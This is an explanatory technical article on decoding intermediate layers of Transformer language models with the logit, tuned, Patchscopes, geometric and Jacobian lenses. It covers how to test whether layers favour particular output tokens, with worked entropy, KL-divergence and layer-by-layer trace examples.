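# Whether individual layers of a language model favour particular output tokens, and how to test it

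## How a model builds a prediction, and what it means for a layer to favour a token

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are Transformers, which send the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and turn only the last layer's output into the prediction. But researchers can decode a provisional prediction from any layer. Some have found that at certain depths of certain models, the same few tokens rank near the top in text after text. Either those layers favour those tokens or the decoding makes it look that way. Finding out which requires first defining "favour".

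### From tokens to probabilities

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token of the text, the token's embedding. For a sense of scale, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. At every position in the text the model carries one such vector upwards through the stack. This is the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

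h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the state that enters layer l, F_l(h_l) is the layer's update, and h_(l+1) is the state that comes out. If we number the layers from 0 and apply the rule over and over, starting from the embedding h_0, we get

h_(l+1) = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_l(h_l)

The hidden state, also called the residual stream, is a running sum. Each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it, so a layer can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

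Each update has two parts, attention followed by a feed-forward part (the MLP). Attention brings in context by reading the states at the current and all earlier positions, whereas the MLP works on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The compact formula above omits the earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP as a sort of memory, in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the state and adds one fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. This suggests how a layer could come to favour a token. If a neuron responds in much the same way in most contexts, it adds much the same vector each time, and that vector raises the scores of the same tokens.

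After the last layer the model normalises the state and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

A model's token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compares two continuations that GPT-2 Small could give to "A report about the Impressionists". The logit of "has" is 3.1 higher than that of "have", so "has" should be exp(3.1), or about 22, times as likely. The model does assign "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%.

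The two common forms of normalisation are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, rescales the vector without subtracting the mean, and usually has no learned shift. Both discard the state's overall length, so an update of a given size has less effect when the state is already long.

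The plain running sum no longer fits every model. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) replaces the single state with several parallel ones, updated by X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l). A_l blends the parallel states into one input for the layer, C_l distributes the layer's output among them, and B_l mixes the old states with each other. The Qwen Team widened the state to four branches with learned gates (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, 2026). Under a method called Attention Residuals, each attention or MLP part receives a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of a fixed sum (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). In models like these, it is unclear what to decode as "the state after layer l". *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, the families that researchers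 have decoded most, all have one.

### Three claims inside one question

To say that a layer favours a token can mean any of the following:

- (a) The state after layer l decodes to the same tokens in many unrelated contexts.
- (b) The update that layer l adds raises the scores of the same tokens in many unrelated contexts.
- (c) A change to layer l changes the probability of those tokens in the model's output.

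Evidence about decoded states is the easiest to collect, but it is rather weak evidence about the updates that individual layers make. The state after layer 30 also includes whatever layers 0 to 29 put there. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites an earlier observation that the last layers often barely change the state. After such a layer, the state may decode to a token with very high confidence even though the layer contributed almost nothing to that result.

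In an invented model with four layers, layer 0 adds 4 points to the score of "the" relative to all other tokens, averaged over many contexts. We can suppose this puts "the" on top. Layers 1 and 2 leave the score unchanged, and layer 3 subtracts the 4 points, so the final prediction doesn't particularly favour "the". Someone who decodes the states after layers 0, 1 and 2 will find "the" on top each time, so claim (a) holds for all three layers, even though only layer 0 raised the token's score.

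Something like this may well happen in real models. Belrose and colleagues note that later layers can learn updates that are far from zero on average, in which case the network may depend on them as a constant correction. Decoding an early state directly leaves that correction out, which biases the resulting distribution in the same way in every context. The shift in LayerNorm has a similar effect. Multiplied by the unembedding, it becomes a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, whatever the state contains. Training balances that constant against the state that leaves the last layer, but the two are not guaranteed to balance at an earlier layer such as layer 5.

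A layer can raise a token's score in every context, as claim (b) requires, without changing the token's final probability. In the invented model, this would happen if layer 3 subtracted the 4 points from "the" only because layer 0 had added them. Without layer 0, layer 3 would have nothing to subtract, and the final probability of "the" would be the same.

A layer can also contribute to a prediction without directly favouring the predicted token. In the sentence about the Impressionists, a middle layer might carry over from "report" the information that the subject is singular, without raising the score of any verb. Later layers could use that information to favour "has" over "have". Deleting the middle layer would then lower the probability of "has".

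Only an intervention can establish claim (c). The usual one is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring how the prediction changes. Peng and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel streams, set two of the streams to zero, and then restored one of the two to see how much of the damage it repaired. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired about 82% of the damage on average over layers, while restoring stream 1 repaired only about 67%, although the two streams were relatively similar. The experiment used one small model of an unusual design and did not examine particular tokens, but it is still a reason not to infer a state's importance from its contents. A trained decoder can also rely on features that have nothing to do with how the model performs, a concern Belrose and colleagues raise about probes in general.

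### One context or many

Suppose a layer puts 90% of its probability on one token. Whether this is a standing preference or a response to the text is impossible to say from a single context. The standard tool for making the distinction is entropy, which measures in bits how widely a distribution spreads:

H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is 1.58 bits for three tokens and 15.6 bits for GPT-2's full vocabulary.

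Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and there are three equally common contexts. Layer X gives A a probability of 0.9 in every context. Layer Y gives a probability of 0.9 to a different token in each context. Layer Z always splits its probability evenly among the three tokens.

| | Context 1 (A, B, C) | Context 2 (A, B, C) | Context 3 (A, B, C) | Entropy in each context | Entropy of the average distribution | Difference |
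|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer X | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Layer Y | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| Layer Z | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

(The last column uses unrounded values, 1.585 minus 0.569 for Y.)

In any single context, the distributions for layers X and Y are equally concentrated, each with an entropy of 0.57 bits. Averaged over the contexts, X's distribution still puts 0.9 on A, while Y's is flat. If the model's final output is also flat on average over these contexts, only X has a token preference.

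The difference in the last column is the information that the context gives about the token, which textbooks call mutual information. To see why, we need the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure in bits of how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. It isn't a distance, as nostalgebraist's post acknowledges after a reader's comment, because its value depends on the order of the distributions. For example, it is 1.35 bits from the flat distribution to layer X's distribution, but 1.02 bits in the other direction.

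Write q_c for a layer's distribution in context c and q̄ for the average over contexts. How much does knowing the context change the prediction? On average, by the mean of D(q_c‖q̄). Split the logarithm in that formula into log₂ q_c(v) minus log₂ q̄(v). The first piece averages to minus the typical entropy within a context. In the second, the q_c in front of the logarithm averages out to q̄, which leaves the entropy of the average distribution. Hence

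mean of D(q_c‖q̄) = H(q̄) − mean of H(q_c)

Knowing the context reduces uncertainty about layer Y's predicted token by 1.02 bits, out of a possible 1.58. For layer X the reduction is zero, because its prediction never changes.

The difference is also zero for Z, which has no favourite. So a difference of zero shows that a layer's decoded prediction does not depend on the context, but the average distribution is still needed to see whether the layer favours any token. Real layers will mostly fall somewhere in between. A layer that gives 0.9 to A in two of the contexts and 0.9 to B in the third still has an entropy of 0.57 bits in each context, but its average distribution has an entropy of 1.17 bits, so the difference is 0.61 bits. Whether this layer favours A depends on how often A is a sensible continuation.

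### What to compare a layer with

An even spread over the vocabulary is a poor baseline for a layer's average distribution, because a few words make up much of any natural-language text. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, counted tokens in the English Wikipedia and found that the ten most common account for 23 to 25% of the text, depending on the model's vocabulary. They then gave models Wikipedia passages that broke off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, about a third of the final top-1 predictions were among those ten. An even spread would give ten tokens 0.02%. Compared with that, the finished model looks biased by a factor of more than a thousand, but this mostly reflects how often those tokens occur in English.

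The gap between a quarter of the text and a third of the predictions probably comes from counting only top-1 tokens. When a passage could continue in many ways, a common word is often the most likely single token, and the count ignores all the probability on rarer words. A layer's top-1 tokens should therefore be compared with the model's final top-1 tokens, and its average probabilities with the final average probabilities.

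Belrose and colleagues compare probabilities. They average a layer's decoded distribution and the model's final output over the same large body of text, then take the KL divergence from the final average to the layer's average. Using the same text also controls for subject matter, since the common tokens in computer code differ from those in an encyclopedia. In the three-token example, layer X scores 1.35 bits if the final output is flat on average. If the final output averages 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, X scores zero because it favours A no more than the final output does on average, even though it still ignores the context.

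Comparing a layer with the model's output misses any preference that the output shares. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to Transformers with random, untrained weights. If these models had no preferences, we would expect their predictions to be spread evenly across tokens. But in a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of 10,000 random sequences. A different random start, with the same embedding and unembedding, gave a different favourite. Li and colleagues attribute this to the MLPs and attention, which push the states of unrelated sequences towards a common direction, so that they produce similar predictions. The strength of the bias varied greatly with the model's design. In a small Llama-2-style model, the favourite was the top prediction only 6 to 9 times in 10,000. They also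 report that these biases persist through training. If so, some of a trained model's preferences were there from the start and reach its output, and comparing its layers with that output will miss them.

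## Decoding a layer's state into token probabilities

Comparing a layer's top-1 tokens or average probabilities with the model's requires decoding the layer's state into probabilities. To do this, the decoder substitutes something for the remaining layers. A poor substitute can make the same tokens appear across many texts, and a very good one can hide tokens whose probability the layer raises.

### The logit lens

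The simplest decoder puts nothing in their place and treats the state as if it were the last one:

1. Run the model on a text and record h_l, the state that enters layer l, at one position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to h_l.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding to get logits.
4. Apply softmax to get probabilities.

nostalgebraist introduced this method in *interpreting GPT* under the name "logit lens". It needs no training. To see what it leaves out, write S_l for the sum of the updates that layer l and all later layers add, and W_U for the unembedding:

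model's logits = W_U · Norm(h_l + S_l)

logit lens = W_U · Norm(h_l)

The two formulas differ only in S_l, so the lens is equivalent to setting every remaining update to zero, as Belrose and colleagues point out. After the last layer no updates remain, so the lens gives the model's exact output. This assumes that each layer normalises its own input and leaves the running sum unnormalised. Most current models work this way, but an older design normalises the sum itself.

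nostalgebraist tried the lens on the 48-layer GPT-2, with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top-1 token was at first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which is correct. After "model with 175" it was "million" and then a comma, where the abstract has "billion". The very early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Further up came words of the right part of speech or register, and then better predictions. By the middle layers, the token that would end up on top usually ranked high already.

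A model could rotate the state at the start of every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions. Its states would hold the same information, but decoding them with the unembedding would produce meaningless tokens. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the state, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which penalizes many small changes less than one large change. Roughly, one change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, whereas ten changes of size 0.1 add a total of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1.

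Both reasons are plausible, but neither guarantees that all layers share the same coordinates. So the state may contain a good prediction even when the lens returns nonsense. One nonsensical early-layer output in the post is "Garland". The logit lens alone can't show whether some layer favours that word or the unembedding doesn't fit the early state.

Step 2 can apply layer normalisation with or without its learned scale and shift. The plots by nostalgebraist leave out both. Including the shift adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score, so two researchers who both report logit-lens results may find that the same layer favours somewhat different tokens.

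### Where the logit lens breaks

GPT-2 turned out to be a favourable case. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracts little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models built along the lines of GPT-3, and proposed a variant that keeps the last layer. It feeds the early state straight into the last layer, F_L, adds that layer's update and decodes the result:

W_U · Norm(h_l + F_L(h_l))

This restores any correction that the last layer makes in every context. But the last layer never received states from much earlier layers during training, so it may not process them sensibly and could raise the probability of the same odd tokens in every context. Belrose and colleagues found the variant only partly successful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

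The plain lens fails in a different way on two other models, BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top-1 token is often the token the model has just read rather than a plausible continuation. GPT-2's states almost never decode to the input token after the first layer.

This failure could be mistaken for a mild preference for common words. If a layer's state always decoded to the current token, about a quarter of its top-1 tokens on English Wikipedia would be among the ten most common, even though the layer favoured none of them. Its average distribution would match the token frequencies in the text, which are probably close to the model's average output, so comparing the two averages would also show little difference.

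The lens works on some models and not on others, partly because setting the missing updates to zero leaves out the constant correction described in the previous section.

Hidden states also tend to have a few dimensions whose values vary far more than the rest. In Pythia-12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. A very large value in one dimension makes the normalisation shrink the values in all the others. Each logit is a weighted sum of these values, so a very large value that has the same sign in most contexts regularly raises the logit of every token with a large weight of that sign on that dimension. Later layers may compensate for this before the real output, but the logit lens skips those layers, so the raised logits would look like a prediction.

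The coordinates drift across layers even without the outliers. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the state vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the matrices often changed sharply at the last layer. Training fits the unembedding to the last layer's output, so the unembedding will not necessarily fit a state from a middle layer.

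### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate the state before decoding it:

tuned lens = W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

For each layer l, Belrose and colleagues train a square matrix A_l, which corrects for the drift, and a vector b_l, leaving the model itself unchanged. For the version of GPT-2 with 1,600 numbers per state, A_l would have 2.56 million entries, while a new unembedding would have about 80 million. They found that training a new unembedding for each layer takes considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gives worse predictions.

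The vector b_l stands in for the missing updates. If A_l changes nothing, the decoder adds the constant b_l where the model would add S_l, the total of the later layers' updates, which varies with context. The constant with the smallest average squared error is the mean of S_l, so b_l should be close to that mean. It needn't match exactly, because training measures error in probabilities rather than squared distance.

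More precisely, the training minimises the mean over contexts of

D(p_c‖q_c)

where p_c is the model's final distribution in context c and q_c is the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own output and not the word that actually comes next. Belrose and colleagues chose it so that the lens has no incentive to learn anything about language that the model hasn't learned.

Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, so the untrained tuned lens is a logit lens. It then runs for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The learning rate starts at 1.0, or 0.25 if the decoder also keeps the last layer, and falls linearly. Each step uses 262,144 tokens, so the run covers about 66 million. Belrose and colleagues used validation data that matched the model's original training data where they could. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, whose validation data are not public,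 they used the Pile, a large open collection of text. Training a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

The usual measure of success is perplexity, which is lower when a distribution gives the true next token more probability. An even choice among 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20. On 16.4 million test tokens per model, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between independently trained models. It also did better for BLOOM 560M, with or without the last layer. On the GPT-Neo model where the logit lens had failed before layer 21, the tuned lens gave readable predictions from earlier layers.

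A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only a modest rise in perplexity, which fits the picture of gradual drift. It also still works after some further training of the model. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. The lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte of text higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

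### What a state allows one to predict

Low perplexity shows that a state contains enough information to predict the model's output. It doesn't show that the layers so far have turned that information into a prediction, or that the model uses it as the lens does. The clearest example is the embedding of "United", which identifies the word. A tuned lens's trained matrix can learn that the model often follows this word with "States", so the lens could rank "States" near the top before any layer has run.

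Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100, as a percentage of depth. On a prompt that leads to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens produced fragments such as "valea" below layer 58, but in the upper layers it showed "Mars" and "red". They chose this prompt and five others to illustrate the lenses' weaknesses, so these examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. A larger comparison covered six types of prompt, each with a known intermediate word that neither appears in the text nor is the next token. The tuned lens recovered these words less reliably than the logit lens.

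In the early layers, the tuned lens may hardly depend on the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing b_l made its distributions nearly the same as those of the logit lens. All of the tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore came from the constant b_l, and they conclude that the lens ignores its input there. That is slightly too strong, since the state still enters the sum, but it is nearly true if b_l is much larger than the state.

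What would a lens that really ignored its input learn to show? It would give one distribution q in every context, and its training loss would split into two terms:

mean of D(p_c‖q) = mean of D(p_c‖p̄) + D(p̄‖q)

Here p̄ is the model's average output. Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p̄, so the lens would show the model's average output at every position, with common words at the top. Suppose "the" has the largest share of that average, at 5%. It would then be the top-1 token in every context. A count of top-1 tokens would suggest an overwhelming preference for "the", while the average distribution would match the model's exactly. Both results would come from b_l and give no information about the layer. This matters for the claim that early layers favour frequent words, on which the logit lens and the tuned lens give opposite results.

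A tuned lens can also hide a real preference. The derivative of D(p‖q) with respect to the lens's logit for token v is proportional to q(v) − p(v). If b_l could move every logit separately, the loss would be at its minimum only when the lens and the model gave each token the same average probability. In GPT-2, b_l has 1,600 numbers to move 50,257 logits, and it acts through the normalisation, so the match can only be approximate. But training still pushes the lens's average probabilities towards the model's, whatever the layer does.

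In the invented model, layer 0 adds 4 points to "the" and layer 3 takes them away. The trained b_l would subtract about 4 points from "the" at layers 1 and 2, so the tuned lens would show no preference there, while the logit lens would show one. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens is off by 4 to 5 bits on average and the tuned lens by far less. This doesn't show that the layers are neutral, because the difference could be an artefact of the logit lens or a real push that later layers cancel. Interventions suggest that the tuned lens mostly relies on features that also matter to the model's output, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

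### Running the remaining layers

Some decoders run the remaining layers instead of approximating them. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) does this by moving the state into a different text. The researcher saves one state while the model processes the original text, then runs the model on a second prompt and replaces the state at a chosen position and layer with the saved one. The layers above that point run as usual. To decode a next token, *Patchscopes* uses a prompt that repeats random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, and inserts the saved state at the prompt's last position. The pattern makes the model more likely to output whatever token the state represents.

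The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases that pass the state directly to the end of the model, unchanged in the logit lens and after an affine map in the tuned lens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured how often each method's top-1 token matched the model's final one in LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia-12B. The repetition prompt consistently did best from layer 10 upwards, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens, and the tuned lens did slightly better than both. However, they used a simpler "tuned lens" than Belrose and colleagues, fitting the map by least squares to reproduce the final state instead of minimizing KL divergence to reproduce the final probabilities. The result therefore doesn't show that the repetition prompt does better than Belrose and colleagues' lens.

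Patchscopes assumes that the second prompt draws out what is in the state and adds little of its own. The state is cut off from its original text, so that text can't contribute anything further, but the remaining layers can still add information that the state did not hold, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. For "The capital of France is", Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, found that Patchscopes gave " Paris" from as early as layer 6 of Phi-2, a 32-layer model from Microsoft. The logit lens gave it only from around layer 24 or 25. Layer 6 may already hold the answer in some form, or its state may hold little more than the question, with the layers above supplying the answer.

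The second prompt is the main worry when testing for token preferences. If a saved state has little influence, the output will mostly reflect what the prompt makes likely, such as one of its example tokens or a punctuation mark, and the same tokens will come up for many different states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that their method is robust to the choice of example tokens, which is reassuring about accuracy. A claim about favourite tokens would still need its own check, such as running the prompt without any saved state and seeing which tokens are most likely.

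When a decoder generates several tokens, the placeholder in the second prompt can also interfere. If the saved state is inserted at layer 20, that position still holds the placeholder's own states in the layers below, and later positions can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect this is why their generated descriptions got worse when they used states from later layers.

Ma and Wolfinger's own decoder, the geometric lens, needs no second prompt or training and has no settings to choose. It runs the remaining layers on the state, but with every attention head giving weight 1 to the current position and 0 to all others. Each attention sublayer then applies a fixed linear map to its input, and no further context can enter. The MLPs work as usual.

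Ma and Wolfinger argue that this reveals the exact concept a state encodes. With attention fixed in this way, the rest of the network divides the possible states into regions, and every state in a region leads to the same top-1 token. The argument holds for piecewise-linear activation functions but needs an approximation for the smooth ones in most current models. A more serious problem is that later layers normally bring in context, and the decoded token is what the model would output if they didn't.

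This can make layers appear to favour generic words when they don't. For "The capital of France is", the geometric lens decodes the early layers of Phi-2 as " a" and " the". But it decodes the state at "is", which in early layers may hold little besides that word, and both tokens are reasonable continuations of "is" alone. Testing whether the early layers favour these tokens would require contexts where neither makes sense as the next word, such as after "United".

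In their main test, Ma and Wolfinger told a model that two cities, such as Marseille and Lyon, had swapped names, and then asked a question about a third, such as where the Louvre is. Most models answered with one of the two irrelevant cities more than 90% of the time. Instead of the model's own output, Ma and Wolfinger took each lens's top token at layer 20 as the answer. On Phi-2, the geometric lens was right in 31 to 56% of cases, depending on the city, Patchscopes in 13 to 55% and the logit lens in 0 to 15%. The geometric lens also did best on Llama-3.1-8B, but was right in only 13 to 36% of cases. These figures somewhat favour the geometric lens, because Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 after seeing that this lens tended to give factually correct tokens at layers 20 to 25. They did not include the tuned lens and ran no causal tests.

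### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built a decoder to find the words that a state makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text. They measure this with derivatives. A small change to one number in the state at layer l changes every number in the final state a little, and the Jacobian matrix lists all these rates of change. Attention also carries the effect to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues average the matrices over positions and over a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each:

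J_l = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t  (over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t)

Jacobian lens = W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the effect was measured on the state before the last layer rather than after it, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

The method assumes that an average rate of change describes what the later layers do with any state. It also has no counterpart to b_l. Suppose layer 3 of the invented model subtracts 4 points from "the" whatever it receives. A small change to the state doesn't alter that subtraction, so the Jacobian doesn't include it, and the lens still shows "the" with its 4 extra points after layer 0. If layer 3 instead cancels whatever surplus of "the" it receives, a small change that favours "the" doesn't affect the output, and the lens no longer shows the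 word. The Jacobian lens can therefore account for corrections that depend on the state, but not for constant ones. Any part of the state that is the same in all contexts can put the same tokens on the list every time.

The average covers later positions, so the lens does not predict the next token and is not meant to. Through most of the network, its distributions were further from Sonnet 4.5's final output than even the logit lens's. It was the best of the three lenses at recovering the known intermediate words, on all six types of prompt. On prompts that needed several reasoning steps, removing its directions from the state also changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Gurnee and colleagues consider the poor match with the output a strength, which seems right for their purpose. But the mismatch rules out the simple test for a token preference. The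 lens's average distribution includes words that tend to come up anywhere in the following text, so it can differ from the average next-token output even if the layer favours no token.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's readings are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers hold little that the model could put into words or the lens fails to decode it. They report that the lens's token vectors at these depths lie in a low-dimensional space. Very different states could therefore produce similar lists of tokens, because the lens discards most of what distinguishes them. These results come from Claude models, whose weights are not public, but Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and a version of the lens for open models.

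## Following one prediction from layer to layer

Each of these decoders turns one state into probabilities. Applying the same decoder to every state leading to a single prediction gives a trace that shows which tokens are most probable after each layer, when the final top token becomes the most probable, and how much the probabilities change afterwards.

### Recording a trace

A model predicts the next token from the state at the last position in the text, so that is the position to follow. To trace what comes after "The Louvre is in", we save the states at "in". Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, split a layer's update into a vector a_l from attention and a vector m_l from the MLP:

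ĥ_l = h_l + a_l

h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l

Decoding ĥ_l, the state between the two steps, as well as h_(l+1) shows in which of them a token gained probability. The whole procedure is:

1. Run the model on the text and save h_0 and then, for every layer, ĥ_l and h_(l+1) at the predicting position.
2. Decode all the saved states with the same lens.
3. Check that the distribution after the last layer equals the model's real output. Some software stores the last state in normalised form, and normalising it a second time gives wrong probabilities.
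4. Calculate the measures below for each decoded distribution.
5. If the model is generating text, add the chosen token and repeat at the new position.

Write q_l for the distribution decoded after layer l, and p for the model's output. The usual measures are:

- the entropy of q_l
- the rank in q_l of the final token, meaning the one that p puts on top
- D(p‖q_l), the KL divergence from the output to the layer's distribution
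- D(q_l‖q_(l−1)), which measures how much the layer changed the distribution
- the top-k overlap, or how many of the k most probable tokens q_l and p have in common
- the change in each token's log-probability, log₂ q_l(v) − log₂ q_(l−1)(v)

The last of these is the most relevant to token preferences, but it is easy to misread, since a token's log-probability can fall simply because another token's logit rose. Comparing the changes in two tokens' log-probabilities avoids this problem, because the difference between them depends only on those two tokens' logits.

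Full traces are difficult to store in practice. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 32 layers, so one trace contains about 4.1 million probabilities, even without the states between attention and MLP. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) keeps only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This distorts the early layers most and can make them look far more concentrated than they are. A distribution spread evenly over Llama's vocabulary has an entropy of 17.0 bits, but a distribution over 256 tokens can have at most 8 bits.

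Truncation can also inflate the divergence. When a token appears in only one of the two lists under comparison, Hu gives it a probability of one in a billion in the other. Suppose an early layer gives some token a probability of 0.5 and the output gives it one in a million, too little to make the list. In D(q_l‖p), the order Hu uses, this token should contribute about 9.5 bits, but with the substitute value it contributes about 14.4. (Hu reports nats, which are 1.44 bits each.)

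The missing entries are a more basic problem for studying token preferences. If a layer raised a rare token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand in every context, a list of 256 tokens would probably never include it. It is safer to calculate the measures from the full distribution before discarding it, and to keep a running sum of each token's probability so that it can be averaged over contexts.

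### A trace with invented numbers

This table uses invented numbers for a five-layer model predicting what follows "The Louvre is in". The model has a vocabulary of four tokens, "the", "a", "Paris" and "London". All entropies, divergences and changes are in bits.

| After layer | Probabilities (the, a, Paris, London) | Entropy | Rank of "Paris" | D(p‖q_l) | D(q_l‖q_(l−1)) | Top-2 overlap | Change for "the" | Change for "Paris" |
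|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15 | 1.65 | 4 | 2.76 | – | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 1.57 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.12 | 1 | +0.26 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.85 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1 | −1.58 | +1.74 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 | 1.49 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 2 | +0.32 | +0.58 |
| 4 (output) | 0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.05 | 1.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 2 | −1.32 | +0.42 |

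The largest change comes at layer 2, where "Paris" gains 1.74 bits and "the" loses 1.58. This difference of 3.32 bits multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "the" by ten, from 1:5 to 2:1. Entropy rises at the same layer because the probabilities are briefly more even as "Paris" overtakes "the". The distribution after layer 1 therefore has lower entropy than the one after layer 2 but is much further from the output, so low entropy doesn't show that a layer is close to the final answer.

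"Paris" leads from layer 2 to the end, which makes layer 2 the saturation layer, the first layer from which the top-1 token stays the same all the way to the output:

saturation layer = the smallest l such that top-1(q_k) = top-1(p) for every k ≥ l

The token must stay on top through every later layer, so a token that leads after layer 5, loses the lead at layer 6 and regains it for good at layer 9 has its saturation layer at 9. Layers after saturation can still change the top token's probability. In the example, the probability of "Paris" doubles after saturation.

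### When the leading tokens settle

Lower places in the ranking can settle too. In the invented trace, second place goes to "London" after layer 2 and to "the" from layer 3 onwards, so it settles one layer later than first place. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) found that the top five places in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL also settle in order on average, first place before second and so on to the fifth. They used the logit lens on 60,000 tokens of news text and recorded the layer at which each place became fixed. They counted only positions where the top token settled within the first 85% of the layers, so the result does not cover predictions whose top token changes after that.

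Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the order arises because the model works through a sequence of tasks. It first determines the top token, then switches to the second, and each switch changes the state in a detectable way. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a state which task the model was on, and it was right 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also took two positions in the same text with the same predicted token, and inserted the state from the saturation layer of one into the next layer at the other. The top token then usually settled at the layer where they had inserted the state. This almost never happened when they took the state from a layer before saturation.

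A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve tasks, is that the leading scores tend to be further apart than those below them. Among 50,000 scores drawn at random from a bell curve, the expected gap between first and second place is roughly twice the gap between second and third. A small update late in the network can therefore reorder fourth and fifth place more easily than first and second. This would also explain why Lioubashevski and colleagues found the same order, up to fourth place, in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights. The insertion result is also less surprising than it looks, because a state from the saturation layer already decodes to the right token, and in its original run the following layers left that token on top.

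Even so, tokens that settle earlier do seem more likely to be correct. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled in second place at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it reached second place only in the last layer.

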